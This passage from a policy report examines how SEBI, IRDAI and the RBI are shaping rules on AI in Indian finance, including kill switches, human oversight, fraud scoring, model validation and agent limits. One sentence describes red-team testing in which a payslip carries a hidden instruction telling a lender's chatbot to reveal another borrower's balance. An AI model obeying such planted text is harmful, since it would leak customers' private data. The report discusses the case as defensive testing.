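In his June 2026 speech *Navigating Volatility in a New World Order*, Pandey promised "detailed guidelines" and said SEBI would draw on a supervisory toolkit for AI from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. In August he said the framework would have tiers and would require kill switches, humans in the loop and controls on data, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi to Issue AI/ML Guidelines for Capital Markets*. In October he said SEBI was also working on a sandbox for AI applications and on graded compliance for stockbrokers, as IANS reported in *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms*.

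On 14 November he said the guidelines would come soon and cover disclosure, accountability and human oversight, according to Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026). A week later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still described them as in preparation, so seventeen months after SEBI made its proposals, there was no final text to compare them with.

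The speeches suggest that SEBI has kept the tiers, disclosure and accountability proposed in the consultation paper. Pandey mentioned bias as a risk in June, but the requirements he listed in August and November did not include fairness testing or anything on herding. These may be too detailed for a speech, but they are also the hardest parts of the proposal to turn into rules, and SEBI might drop or soften them.

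If a broker's system starts sending faulty orders, someone needs to be able to stop it within seconds using a kill switch. But stopping it can leave a client exposed. For example, the system may have sold the shares that were protecting the client against a loss on a futures contract, but not yet closed the contract. The broker would need staff who know which positions are open and can complete the remaining trades by hand.

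Human oversight also has to suit the speed of the work. An adviser who reviews 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to spot a retired client with 80% in small-company shares but not to check the reasoning. Nobody can approve individual orders from a program that sends hundreds a second, but people can set limits in advance, watch for unusual patterns and switch the program off. If the guidelines require a human in the loop without distinguishing between these cases, firms may hire people to approve outputs without checking them.

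The guidelines will be binding if SEBI issues them in a section 11 circular, as it did with the 2019 reporting duty. If it issues them as "guiding principles", the consultation paper's term for them, Regulation 16C will remain the main binding rule. In that case, SEBI could still use the principles to judge whether a firm took its responsibility seriously.

SEBI acted faster on the danger that attackers will use AI. On 5 May 2026 it issued its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection*, which named Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of a tool that can find software weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. According to TaxGuru, SEBI told firms to install security patches immediately, monitor their systems continuously and use AI to look for their own weaknesses. It also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai,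 through which exchanges and other firms share information about threats. A broker that follows the advisory will be harder to break into, but its advice tool could still make errors, such as mistaking 24 months for 24 years.

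## IRDAI and AI in insurance

By early December 2026, IRDAI had issued no separate rule on AI. It had set up a working group on AI but had not published the group's recommendations, which were due in September. Insurers that use AI still have to follow IRDAI's general rules on cyber security, outsourcing, fraud and the treatment of policyholders.

### What IRDAI has published on AI

IRDAI was interested in AI as early as July 2018, when its working group on insurance technology listed wearable devices, car sensors, chatbots for claims and AI in underwriting among the technologies likely to reshape the business, according to Legal 500's *IRDAI's Regulatory Sandbox Regulations 2025*, by lawyers at Tuli & Co. IRDAI then spent several years encouraging insurers to go digital.

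IRDAI became more concerned about AI in 2026, mainly about security. In May it emailed insurers asking them to review their defences against attacks that use frontier AI (the most advanced models) and report back by 22 May, according to ETBFSI's *IRDAI Asks Insurers to Assess Exposure to Frontier AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

IRDAI created the working group by an order of 17 June 2026, which Taxguru's *IRDAI Forms AI Working Group to Strengthen Governance in Insurance Sector* (2026) reprints. Sandeep K Shukla, director of IIIT Hyderabad, chairs it. Three of the other six members head information security at SBI Life, Star Health and IRDAI itself. The other three are ICICI Lombard's chief risk officer, a scientist from the government's cyber emergency team and a former head of the RBI's technology subsidiary. IRDAI appointed nobody from an actuarial, medical or consumer body, although the group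 may invite outside experts.

The group's task is much broader than security. IRDAI asked it to assess the AI systems insurers use, propose governance and audit frameworks, and consider whether the industry needs stress tests for AI risks. The order mentions claims and fraud prevention as areas for the governance framework but not pricing, which raises some of the hardest fairness questions. Libatique (2026), in *India's insurance regulator steps in to govern AI adoption*, expected the recommendations to form the basis of the sector's first formal AI governance framework.

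### How insurers use AI

IRDAI's chair, Ajay Seth, said on 19 November that nearly 85% of insurers used AI in some form, according to Business Standard's *Irdai chief flags insurers seeking personal data before premium quotes* (2026). He was citing a recent study by a group of experts, most likely the working group. The figure is far above the 20.8% the RBI found among lenders in 2025, but the RBI's sample included many small co-operative banks. Both figures include firms that use very little AI.

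Insurers use AI in underwriting to read an applicant's documents and estimate the risk. The consultancy BCG put the efficiency gains at up to 36%, according to Lokmat Times' *GenAI driving over 30 pc productivity gains for India's insurance industry* (2025). The figure doesn't measure whether the underwriting decisions were right.

Motor insurers can also use data from the car to set prices. In July 2022, after several firms had tested the idea, IRDAI allowed insurers to sell add-ons priced by how much or how well the owner drives. These are added to policies that cover damage to the owner's car. The products tested used data such as distance, braking and time of day. Legal 500 reports similar tests in health insurance, where insurers tracked customers' habits through wearable devices and offered rewards for healthy habits.

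Of the uses of AI in insurance, fraud detection affects claimants most directly. Policybazaar, an online distributor, reported in June 2025 that AI flagged about 11% of term insurance cases and 16% of savings plan cases for possible fraud, according to Lokmat Times (2025). Policybazaar also credited AI with improving claim accuracy "by 14 times". The company must have been measuring something other than accuracy in the ordinary sense, which can rise fourteenfold only if it starts below about 7%.

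The share of cases flagged matters because fraud is usually much rarer than honest claims. Suppose a health insurer's model also flags 11% of claims, or 110 in every 1,000, and 20 of those 1,000 are fraudulent. Even if the model catches all 20, the other 90 claims it flags are honest. That makes it a very poor tool for rejecting claims, though it can still be a good one for choosing which to investigate.

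Fraudsters also use AI. At a conference in October 2026, insurance executives discussed how language models can both forge documents and help detect forgeries, and called for human oversight, according to Business Standard's *Insurers need stronger safeguards against AI-driven fraud, say experts* (2026). If insurers can no longer trust a hospital bill on sight, they will probably rely more on models that look for suspicious patterns across many claims.

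### The general rules that apply

| Rules | Main duty for an insurer that uses a model |
|---|---|
| Cyber security guidelines (April 2026) | Protect data according to its sensitivity, put security terms in suppliers' contracts, and test systems for weaknesses |
| Outsourcing rules (2024) | Keep data confidential and preserve IRDAI's access when a service provider supports regulated work |
| Policyholder protection rules (2024) | Resolve complaints within 14 days and give reasons for refusing them |
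| Fraud monitoring rules (deadline April 2026) | Set up a fraud monitoring committee and share verified fraud data with other insurers |
| Sandbox regulations (2025) | Take sole responsibility for an experiment and report on its results |

The cyber security guidelines have the widest reach. IRDAI's circular, reprinted by TaxGuru, applies them to insurers, brokers, comparison websites and the administrators who process health claims. Each firm's security risk committee must now meet at least quarterly instead of twice a year, according to Informist's *IRDAI issues revised rules on information, cybersecurity; effective FY27* (2026). DSCI, an industry body for data protection, lists regular audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks) among the requirements. Like SEBI's advisory, these requirements protect models from attackers but do not guard against errors the models make.

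IRDAI has enforced its rules on data, fining Star Health ₹3.39 crore (₹33.9 million) in July 2025 for deficiencies in its data safeguards and cyber security controls. Insurers must keep records of Indian policies and claims only in data centres in India, so an insurer that sends claims to a vendor's model abroad must still hold the records in India.

IRDAI's sandbox lets firms test products that would otherwise break one of its rules, except rules on matters such as capital and solvency. It attracted 358 applications in its first two rounds. A firm must follow the data protection Act throughout the test and send IRDAI a report, including feedback from policyholders, within 30 days of finishing. But a firm needs the sandbox only if its product would break a rule. Using a model to score claims for fraud breaks no rule by itself, so an insurer can do this without a supervised trial like the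 sandbox.

### A health claim flagged as fraud

Suppose a shopkeeper in Lucknow bought a family health policy in June 2026. In October, the shopkeeper's daughter spent four days in a small private hospital with dengue. The shopkeeper paid the ₹84,000 bill and claimed it from the insurer, whose model gave the claim a fraud score of 91 out of 100. The policy was only four months old, and the hospital had submitted eleven almost identical claims in three weeks, a pattern that either a fraud ring or a dengue outbreak would produce.

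When a model flags a health insurance claim, a sensible insurer would have an investigator call the hospital and check the blood tests with the laboratory. IRDAI's May 2024 circular on health insurance requires the insurer's product management committee or a three-member claims review committee to approve a rejection, so the model can't lawfully reject the claim alone. However, a committee that reviews 60 flagged claims in a four-hour meeting has four minutes for each, and may do little more than read the model's score.

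A flag can also hurt the shopkeeper by delaying payment, even if the insurer never rejects the claim. The insurer might ask for the discharge summary, then the pharmacy receipts, then the nurse's notes, while the shopkeeper waits for the ₹84,000. Seth has criticised such repeated requests and said insurers should state what they need at the start, according to Business Standard's *Irdai to form working groups on real-time health claims tracking, metrics* (2026).

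If the insurer rejects the claim on 2 November, citing the policy's fraud clause, and the shopkeeper complains on 4 November, the insurer must acknowledge the complaint immediately. It can ask for more information only once, by 11 November, and should resolve the complaint by 18 November. If it still refuses to pay, its reply must give reasons "with specific reference to the relevant terms and conditions of the policy".

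This is better than what the tailor in Nagpur could expect from an NBFC, since the RBI's complaint provisions don't specify what the reply must contain. But a letter that cites the fraud clause and alleges a false claim would arguably be enough, even if it left out the eleven similar claims. The shopkeeper most needs to know about those claims, because local dengue figures could explain them. The complaint rules also don't require the insurer to mention that a model flagged the claim.

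The shopkeeper complains to the insurer first, directly or through Bima Bharosa, IRDAI's online complaints portal. If the insurer rejects the complaint, the shopkeeper can go to the insurance ombudsman, whose award binds the insurer, or to a consumer court. An insurer that misses the 14-day limit must explain the delay and tell the shopkeeper about both options. In July 2025, IRDAI proposed an additional ombudsman inside each insurer, and in November 2025 the finance ministry proposed allowing appeals against ombudsmen's awards. According to Legal 500, both proposals are still drafts.

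The shopkeeper would have a good chance on appeal. Seth said that insurers' senior officials decide around 60% of the grievances they reconsider for the policyholder, and that ombudsmen do the same in around 60% of the remaining cases they hear. If senior officials reconsidered 100 complaints and every unsuccessful complainant went on to the ombudsman, about 84 would win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to complain, so this does not mean that insurers get most rejections wrong. But a fraud model trained on past rejections will still learn the mistakes along with the correct decisions.

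A wrong rejection could also count against the shopkeeper at other insurers. Outlook Money's *Irdai Tightens Cybersecurity Rules, Asks Insurers To Enhance System To Prevent Fraud* reports that insurers must now share verified fraud data through the Insurance Information Bureau. Neither a score of 91 nor a committee's four-minute review should count as verification. If the ombudsman later orders the insurer to pay, someone also needs to remove the shopkeeper from the shared data.

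### Prices, proxies and the risk pool

Unfair pricing is harder to identify in insurance than in lending because insurers normally charge people according to their risk. A health insurer may have a good reason to charge more in a postcode where hospitals are expensive, but if the postcode is also a proxy for religion or caste, the price difference may be partly discrimination. One test is to compare what each group pays with what it claims. Suppose all families pay ₹20,000 a year, but those in one neighbourhood claim ₹10,000 on average while those elsewhere claim ₹15,000. The families in the first neighbourhood are overpaying relative to their risk.

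Car data creates a similar problem. A nurse who drives home at 2 a.m. may pay more if the insurer sets premiums by time of day. Night driving may be riskier, but the nurse can't choose when the shift ends.

An unbiased model can still cause harm. For example, 100 people whose medical costs average ₹10,000 a year might each pay about that much, before the insurer's expenses. A more accurate model might find that 80 of them will cost ₹6,000 each and the other 20 will cost ₹26,000 each. If the insurer charges accordingly, most people save money, but the sickest may no longer be able to afford cover. A test for proxies would not detect this problem, because every price is accurate.

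Seth has said that larger risk pools let insurers manage risk better and that small pools make products more expensive. But IRDAI is also considering a national health ID for policyholders, which Seth said could help insurers underwrite better and offer an individual "a more competitive price", according to Free Press Journal's *IRDAI To Set Up Two Working Groups For Real-Time Health Insurance Claim* (2026). The same information could raise the price for someone with a long medical history. The European Union treats AI that prices life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk. India's general insurance rules do not settle how finely an insurer may divide its customers.

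Policyholders would struggle to notice any of this. Seth complained in November that some firms demand personal information before showing a price. A customer who has to enter a phone number and medical details to get a quote can't easily find out whether a neighbour would get a lower one.

### Whether IRDAI should wait

The best argument for IRDAI to wait before writing AI rules is that it asked experts for a framework in June and should read that first. Its general rules already require insurers to answer complaints and protect data, and the IT ministry's voluntary AI guidelines cover insurers too. IRDAI has also been moving from detailed rules to principles since 2024, and a detailed AI rule could soon be out of date. International practice gives some support for waiting. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of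 Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), belongs to a series that offers supervisors advice and examples without adding requirements.

The case for acting sooner is that most insurers already use AI, and complaints can't reveal much about it. The shopkeeper doesn't know that a model was involved, so the complaint will be about a rejected dengue claim, not AI. IRDAI can't find the pattern in its own data either. Seth said in November that no system yet records why insurers reject all or part of a claim, Free Press Journal reported. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it.

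Pricing should probably wait for the working group, or for a group that includes actuaries, because it involves choosing how much healthy people should pay towards sick people's costs. Claims are easier to address. Seth has put claims first among the changes the industry needs, according to Business Standard's *Insurance must expand at 1.5-2x GDP growth rate* (2026), and in November announced a separate industry group to standardise the reasons insurers give for rejecting claims. That group could add a field showing whether a model had flagged the claim. IRDAI could then compare how often ombudsmen overturn flagged and unflagged rejections, which would help it identify, for example, an insurer whose model wrongly flagged claims from dengue outbreaks as fraud.

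## The RBI's model risk guidance of 2026

The RBI went further than IRDAI in 2026. On 3 December it issued guidance on how banks, NBFCs and the other firms it regulates should manage the risks of their models. The guidance covers every kind of model, from spreadsheets to AI, whether built in-house or obtained from an outside provider.

### From the June draft to the December guidance

The RBI published draft guidance on model risk on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. The RBI (2026) explained that lenders now used models for many more kinds of decision, so weak oversight could cost them money, interrupt their work or damage their reputations. Its 2024 draft had covered only credit models. Before that draft, the RBI had warned NBFCs about relying too much on algorithmic credit models, according to The Statesman's *RBI asks fintech firms, digital payment cos to ensure responsible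 innovation*. The 2026 draft also covered models for fraud detection, customer service, cyber defence and anything else a lender does.

The RBI issued the final guidance about four months after comments closed. EconoTimes' report confirms the main structure of the June draft but leaves out many of its details, which the RBI may have changed.

| Subject | Reported in the final guidance | Confirmed only in the June draft |
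|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same kinds of firm; third-party models included | Full definition of a model; the spreadsheet illustration |
| Governance | Board-approved framework; board's risk committee approves high-risk models | Inventory; ten-year records; committee oversight of every third-party model |
| Risk tiers | Factors to consider; review at least once a year | Rule against one factor diluting another |
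| Validation | Independent validation, even if the provider has done its own | When to validate; three months to report the results |
| Third-party models | Lender accountable for outcomes | Contract terms on documents, audits and exit |
| AI | Human review, override, suspension and deactivation | Explainability, hallucination, bias, adversarial testing, customer disclosure |

The June draft had no start date or transition period, and EconoTimes reports none for the final guidance. The 2024 draft would have given lenders six months to validate their existing models. Without a deadline, an NBFC with a dozen unvalidated models has to choose which to validate first, and it makes sense to start with the one it uses to approve loans.

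### What counts as a model

In the draft, the RBI described a model as having three parts: inputs such as data and assumptions, a method for processing them, and results that the lender uses in its business. A tool that materially affects decisions counts as a model even if the lender has never called it one.

The RBI gave the example of a loan-pricing spreadsheet. The spreadsheet takes in the type of borrower, the length of the loan, the credit score and the value of any collateral, then applies a grid of interest rates and margins to produce the final rate. It counts as a model because it sets what borrowers pay, even though someone might think of it as a calculator.

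Under this definition, the NBFC in the loan example has at least three models. The vendor's system produces the tailor's score of 580, a rule in the NBFC's own software rejects everyone below 600, and a spreadsheet prices the loans of those who pass. The fintech may add a fourth if it uses AI to read bank statements. *RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026*, a note for NBFCs from Vinod Kothari Consultants, predicted that many NBFCs would find they had more models than they thought.

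The broad definition is useful because harm often comes from how models are combined. The vendor might recalibrate its scores so that 620 means what 600 used to mean. The new scores would be sound, but the NBFC's old cut-off of 600 would let in riskier borrowers, and a validator who looked only at the vendor's model would miss the problem.

### The board, the managers and the inventory

Under the draft, the board approves the framework for managing model risk and the policy for sorting models into tiers, and decides how much model risk the lender will accept. The board's risk management committee reads the validation reports on high-risk models and decides whether to deploy those models. Senior managers find the staff and keep the framework running.

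The RBI also wanted three "lines of defence". The first is the model's owner, who makes sure the model suits its purpose. The second is a separate function that manages model risk and validates models, and the third is internal audit.

*RBI's Draft Model Risk Management Guidance*, from the newsletter All About Fintech, listed four roles for every model (owner, developer, validator and approver) and warned that keeping the validator independent would be costly for firms with small teams. When a lender buys a model, the vendor fills the developer's role. An NBFC could then make its head of lending the owner and leave approval to the risk committee. It would still need a validator who neither owns nor uses the scoring model, which rules out most of the people at a small lender who understand credit.

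Each lender would keep an inventory of its models, including those under development and those it had retired, and would use only models listed there. Each entry would name the people responsible for the model and give its risk tier, intended use and main test findings. The entry would also list the other models that feed into the model or depend on it. From such an entry, the NBFC would know to check its cut-off and its pricing spreadsheet whenever the vendor recalibrated the score.

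Retired models would stay in the inventory for at least ten years. If the NBFC stopped using a version of the scoring model in April 2027 but kept it as a backup until October 2028, the ten years would run to October 2038. The NBFC would have to keep the documentation for as long, and for AI models it would have to be good enough for someone to trace and reproduce results. This would help an auditor who finds only an age, an occupation, an income and a score in the tailor's file. But the auditor would also need the exact data the model received when it scored the tailor, and the draft does not clearly say that a lender must keep this for every applicant.

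### Why a simple model can be high-risk

A model's risk tier determines how thoroughly the lender validates the model, who approves it and how closely it is monitored. The lender sets the tier based on the model's materiality (its importance to the business and to customers) and complexity (how hard it is to understand and oversee), and may also consider regulatory concerns. For AI models, the draft adds two factors, which are how heavily the lender relies on the output and how much the model does without human involvement.

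The RBI did not prescribe a formula, but the draft says one factor should not offset or dilute another. The simplest formula, an average, breaks this rule. Suppose the NBFC scores each model from 1 to 5 on both factors and treats 4 or more as high-risk. (These figures and the others in the loan example are illustrative.) The pricing spreadsheet scores 5 for materiality because it sets the rate on every loan, and 1 for complexity because anyone can read its formulas. The average is 3, so the spreadsheet falls in a medium tier and a manager can approve it without the risk committee.

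Suppose someone copies a formula wrongly, and the spreadsheet adds 4 percentage points twice for borrowers with no credit history, so they pay 26% interest instead of 22%. On a ₹60,000 loan repaid over a year, the error costs each borrower about ₹1,400, or about ₹70 lakh (₹7 million) across 5,000 such loans. The spreadsheet's simplicity makes the mistake easier to find, but the medium tier makes it less likely that anyone will look.

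Changing the weights would not easily fix the average, because the NBFC would have to give materiality at least 75% of the weight to raise the spreadsheet's score to 4. Taking the higher of the two scores fixes this problem but creates another.

| Model | Materiality | Complexity | Average | Higher score | Materiality, plus 1 if complexity is 4 or 5 (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's credit score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
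| Pricing spreadsheet | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI that sorts office email | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |

If the NBFC uses the higher score, its directors end up approving an email sorter. The method in the last column avoids this by starting from materiality and letting complexity raise the result but not lower it. This seems defensible, although a strict reader could object that the email sorter's low materiality now offsets its high complexity. The RBI's own example covers only the reverse case: low complexity should not "disproportionately" reduce the tier of a highly material model. The method also focuses the committee's time on the models where customers have the most to lose.

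EconoTimes reports that the final guidance keeps materiality, complexity and effects on consumers among the factors, but does not mention the rule on dilution. Lenders would still do well to follow that rule.

### Validation, approval and change

Under the draft, a lender validates a model before and after deployment, after it changes, when an event raises a concern, and at regular intervals. The validator examines the model's data, assumptions, design and performance, and whether the lender is using it for its intended purpose. The 2024 draft would have required validation at least once a year, but the 2026 draft lets each lender set the interval.

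How much a validator can learn depends on the number of loans. In the Tiruppur case, the vendor's model predicted a 4% default rate, but the true rate rose to 7%. If the NBFC has made 100 loans there and seven default, it can't be sure that anything has changed. Even if the 4% estimate were correct, there would be seven or more defaults in 100 loans about one time in nine by chance. With 400 loans, the chance of 28 or more defaults would be below one in 200. A large lender could therefore find the problem within months, while a small one might wait years for enough loans. The small lender could get an earlier but less conclusive indication from missed first instalments.

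The validator's report should reach the risk committee, or its delegate, within three months of completion. That limit is harmless for a new model, which can't be used without approval, but rather slow for one already in use. If the NBFC makes 150 loans a month in Tiruppur, it could misprice another 450 before the report arrives.

The risk committee approves high-risk models, and managers can approve others. A lender may approve a model that falls short of its standards if it records why, sets a deadline for fixing the problem and monitors the model more closely. After launch, the lender checks that the live system gives the same results as the tested one. A model that passed every test will still fail if the live app sends it annual income when it was built to use monthly income.

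Under the 2024 draft, directors might have had to approve every monthly retraining. In 2026 the RBI instead proposed that each lender define a "material change". Material changes would require the model to be validated and approved again, while smaller changes would need only a documented assessment of their effects. The lender would also log each version and keep a way to undo a change that goes wrong.

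A poor definition would let serious changes through. Suppose the NBFC runs the vendor's April update on its last 1,000 applicants before using it. The update rejects 60 tailors and shopkeepers whom the old version approved, and approves 60 salaried applicants whom the old version rejected, so it changes 12% of decisions. The approval rate would not show this, because both versions approve 600 applicants. A better test would count the changed decisions and identify who was affected.

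When the lender retires a model, it tells everyone who depends on that model. It also needs a fallback in case a model fails suddenly, such as an older version or a manual process.

### The additional principles for AI

Under the draft, each lender sets explainability thresholds for its AI models, with higher thresholds for models that have a large effect on customers. The RBI did not say who must be able to understand a model's results. An NBFC might require that a complaints officer be able to name the two factors that most lowered any rejected applicant's score in its credit model, but set no such requirement for an email sorter.

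A lender may use a model that it can't fully explain, but it needs to compensate with more testing, limits on use, and checks on the output before acting on it. DSCI, the data protection industry body, writes in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) that if a model cannot be explained, "it must be constrained". The NBFC, for example, might use the vendor's score to approve applicants automatically but have an underwriter examine every refusal.

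To limit hallucination, the RBI wanted restrictions on what a generative model can do. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about early repayment could copy the charge, say 3%, from the borrower's loan record, and pass the question to a member of staff if the record has no figure. The language model would be no more accurate, but it would no longer generate the charge, which is the riskiest part of the answer.

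Lenders would also check whether models treat some groups of customers unfairly, and recalibrate or redesign those that do. One test is to compare default rates among borrowers with similar scores. If 3% of cash earners who scored between 600 and 620 defaulted, against 6% of salaried borrowers, the model is underrating cash earners. The NBFC can run this test because it knows how its borrowers earn their money. The draft doesn't explain how to test for bias against groups that a lender can't identify, such as castes.

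Other checks concern reliability. A model should work on data it has not seen before, avoid relying on coincidental patterns, and give similar answers to similar inputs. If the tailor's application scored 592 on Monday and 606 on Tuesday, the loan decision would depend on which day the model scored it. If the model's scores vary like this, the NBFC could send everyone scoring between 585 and 615 to an underwriter.

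**Adversarial testing.** Under the draft, lenders would test all AI models with unusual inputs and attempts at manipulation. This would include structured challenges such as red teaming, particularly for generative and customer-facing models. Testers of the NBFC's chatbot, for example, might upload a payslip containing a hidden instruction to reveal another borrower's balance.

**Provider updates.** Under the draft, lenders should consider how a provider's updates might change a model's behaviour, and strictly control automatic updates. A lender can assess an update beforehand only if it knows the update is coming. The contract terms listed in the draft do not specifically include notice of updates, so the NBFC should ask for notice and for the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. It could also submit the same 200 fictitious applications to the vendor's system every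 morning. If the scores changed overnight, the NBFC would know that something had changed, even without notice from the vendor.

**Telling customers.** Under the draft, a person using an AI system such as a chatbot should be told that it is AI and what its limits are, and should be able to switch to a human. DSCI read this duty as also covering AI that drives decisions about customers, but the draft applies it to models that have an "interface" with them. Like the FREE-AI committee's version, it would therefore do little for the tailor, who never deals with the scoring model directly.

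### How many people human oversight needs

EconoTimes reports that under the final guidance, people should be able to intervene in, override, suspend or deactivate an AI system, and should review its outputs and decisions for anomalies. The draft allowed several arrangements, including a "human in the loop", who approves a decision before it takes effect, and a "human on the loop", who watches the system and steps in when necessary.

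Suppose the NBFC makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and a proper review of one takes 15 minutes.

| Share reviewed | Decisions a month | Reviewer hours | Full-time staff (160 hours a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 500 | 125 | 0.8 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 15.6 |

Reviewing 2% of decisions is affordable and enough to catch a large error. The vendor's faulty April update led the NBFC to reject 1,200 good applicants in three months, or about 400 a month. A random monthly sample of 200 decisions would include about eight of them. If the NBFC refuses 4,000 applicants a month and takes its whole sample from the refusals, it would find about 20 without reviewing any more decisions. It would still need to check approvals from time to time, since a model can also approve people who cannot repay.

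Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random sample of 200 will miss it about 82% of the time. Complaints are a better way to find such cases, if someone investigates them.

All these figures depend on reviewers noticing mistakes, which they often may not do. The RBI named automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily) and decision fatigue as risks the lender must address. A reviewer who sees the score of 580 first will be inclined to find reasons for it. The NBFC could hide the score until the reviewer has reached a view, and limit each reviewer to perhaps 16 cases a day. It could also slip ten applications with known errors into each month's sample. If the reviewers caught only three, the NBFC would know that its oversight was largely ineffective.

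The "kill switch" provision attracted the most attention. According to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), no AI model should operate unless the lender can shut it down immediately. The draft is a little less absolute. It lists kill switches among the ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, but does not specify how fast they must work.

The NBFC can easily switch off the scoring model, but applications will keep coming. At 10,000 a month, it gets about 400 each working day. If an underwriter needs 45 minutes to assess one from scratch, it would need about 38 underwriters to keep up. Since it doesn't have them, it can make applicants wait, go back to the last version of the model that worked, or use a simple scorecard for a few days. It should choose one of these before anyone has to switch the model off, because a manager who expects chaos will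 hesitate to do it.

### When the vendor discloses little

Under the RBI's older rules, an NBFC's duties could depend on whether it had licensed a vendor's model or outsourced the work. The new guidance removes this difficulty by making the NBFC accountable for the model's outcomes in both cases. The NBFC should also have the model validated independently, even if the vendor provides a certificate.

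The draft adds that the contract should give the lender enough documentation to validate the model, as well as audit rights for the lender and the RBI. If a provider does not disclose enough about an AI model, a later paragraph has the lender identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model. This seems to let the lender use, with precautions, a model that the documentation requirement should rule out.

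The NBFC can still learn a lot about the vendor's model without seeing inside it. It could compare the vendor's past scores with actual repayments. It could also invent 500 applicants and submit each one twice, once with wages paid into a bank account and once with the same wages paid in cash. If the cash version scored 60 points lower on average, the NBFC would have found the April error. Finally, it could build a basic scorecard from income, existing debts and repayment history, and check whether the vendor's model predicts defaults any better. If the two do about equally well, the NBFC has little reason to accept the secrecy.

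These tests can't show whether the training data was lawful or accurate, or how the model will treat people unlike those the NBFC tested it on. The vendor also has to permit the tests. Even so, testing the model on the NBFC's own borrowers is probably more useful than reading the vendor's documentation, which may be good but describe borrowers in another city.

Kakkar and Varma, two lawyers, doubted in *Emerging Architecture of Accountability for AI in India’s Financial Sector* that smaller banks and NBFCs had the leverage to get these terms from large AI providers. They suggested standard assurance reports, common audit documents and ways for regulators to gain access. The RBI's final guidance keeps independent validation even where a provider offers its own assurance, so a standard report could help the lender's validator but not replace the validation. That seems right for the part of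 the validation that depends on the lender's own customers. For the rest, NBFCs that use the same scoring service could share a validator, much as the outsourcing rules let them share an audit. The validator would examine the design and training data, and each NBFC would check the results on its own loans. The draft neither provides for this nor clearly forbids it.

### Small co-operative banks

The draft calls for proportionality but has no exemption or simplified version for the smallest firms. The same principles apply to the largest bank and to an urban co-operative bank with deposits of ₹80 crore (₹800 million). In the RBI's 2025 survey, none of the smallest class of urban co-operative banks used AI, but they surely have spreadsheets, some of which will count as models.

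Proportionality can work well for a spreadsheet. A co-operative bank could ask an employee from another department to calculate the rate on twenty loans by hand, compare the answers with the spreadsheet's and write a page about the result. This check would be independent, take a day and probably catch the doubled 4 percentage points.

Bought models are harder for such a bank to validate. If an outside validator charges ₹3 lakh per model, a bank with four models would pay ₹12 lakh. A bank of this size might make a profit of ₹40 lakh a year, so validation would take 30% of it. The bank would probably avoid AI, or buy it and validate it badly.

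The draft would make matters worse by requiring the board's risk committee to give "enhanced oversight" to every third-party model, whatever its tier. A large bank that builds its own minor tools can leave them to managers, but a small bank buys nearly everything, so its directors would have to oversee even a purchased email sorter. Requiring the committee to oversee only higher-tier third-party models would make more sense. EconoTimes does not report whether the RBI made this change.

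DSCI had listed proportionality as a subject its members might comment on. The final guidance covers the same range of firms as the draft, including base-layer NBFCs. An industry federation that validated common products for its members would help small banks more than another general statement about proportionality.

### AI agents

Kakkar and Varma approved of the RBI's decision to define a model by its effects and avoid labels such as "agentic AI". The definition almost certainly covers an agent that makes or influences lending decisions, and the draft's emphasis on autonomy would tend to put such an agent in a high tier. It's much less clear how a lender should validate the agent.

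A scoring model only makes predictions, so a validator can compare them with what happened. Suppose the NBFC instead uses an agent to deal with borrowers who have missed a payment. The agent reads the account, chooses whom to contact, negotiates a new date, changes the record and schedules a reminder. If it has five options at each of six steps, there are 15,625 possible sequences. A validator who tested 500 of them would cover about 3%, before accounting for the different things borrowers might say.

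The NBFC would therefore have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do. It could let the agent move a due date by up to ten days and waive a late fee of up to ₹500, and require a person to approve anything else. The draft's provisions on access controls and connections to other systems would support this, but they don't mention transaction limits.

Shutting down an agent can also leave work half finished. If the NBFC stops the agent after it has promised new payment dates to 300 borrowers but updated only 120 accounts, the other 180 borrowers may be charged late fees even if they pay on the agreed dates. The NBFC would need a log of every promise and someone to complete the updates. EconoTimes reports no separate rules on agents in the final guidance, so lenders will have to work out such precautions themselves.

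### How much "should" demands

The RBI wrote in its 2024 draft that lenders "shall" validate their credit models, but changed this to "should" in the 2026 draft. Some commentators paid little attention to the difference. The Vinod Kothari note described validation and human oversight as mandatory, and DSCI called explainability a "hard requirement".

These descriptions overstate the legal position, since an NBFC would not breach a Direction merely by never validating its pricing spreadsheet. It would struggle to justify that to an inspector, though, so the commentators may be right about what large lenders will do in practice.

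The weaker wording matters most when a lender has to persuade someone else, such as a vendor that refuses to grant audit rights. The NBFC can reply that the RBI expects them, but the vendor can point out that the RBI has not required them. The NBFC can insist if the arrangement counts as material outsourcing, because binding Directions already require audit rights. If it counts as a software licence, the NBFC has only the guidance, which sets the same expectations for both arrangements.

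There are good reasons to begin with "should" rather than "must". The RBI can't yet know what counts as an adequate fairness test or explainability threshold for every kind of model, and a binding rule might have led lenders to run whatever test was easiest to document. But accountability, an inventory and basic validation are much better understood. The RBI was willing to make the equivalent duties binding for credit models in 2024, and it could have made these binding too while leaving the rest as guidance.

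### What borrowers would get

The draft has only two sentences on consumer protection. The first is that a lender should not use a model that harms consumers, which is impossible to follow literally because every credit model leads lenders to reject some people who would have repaid. The second is that a lender's complaints process should cover consumer-facing models. This has the same weakness as the disclosure rule, since a lender could say that a scoring model working in the background is not consumer-facing.

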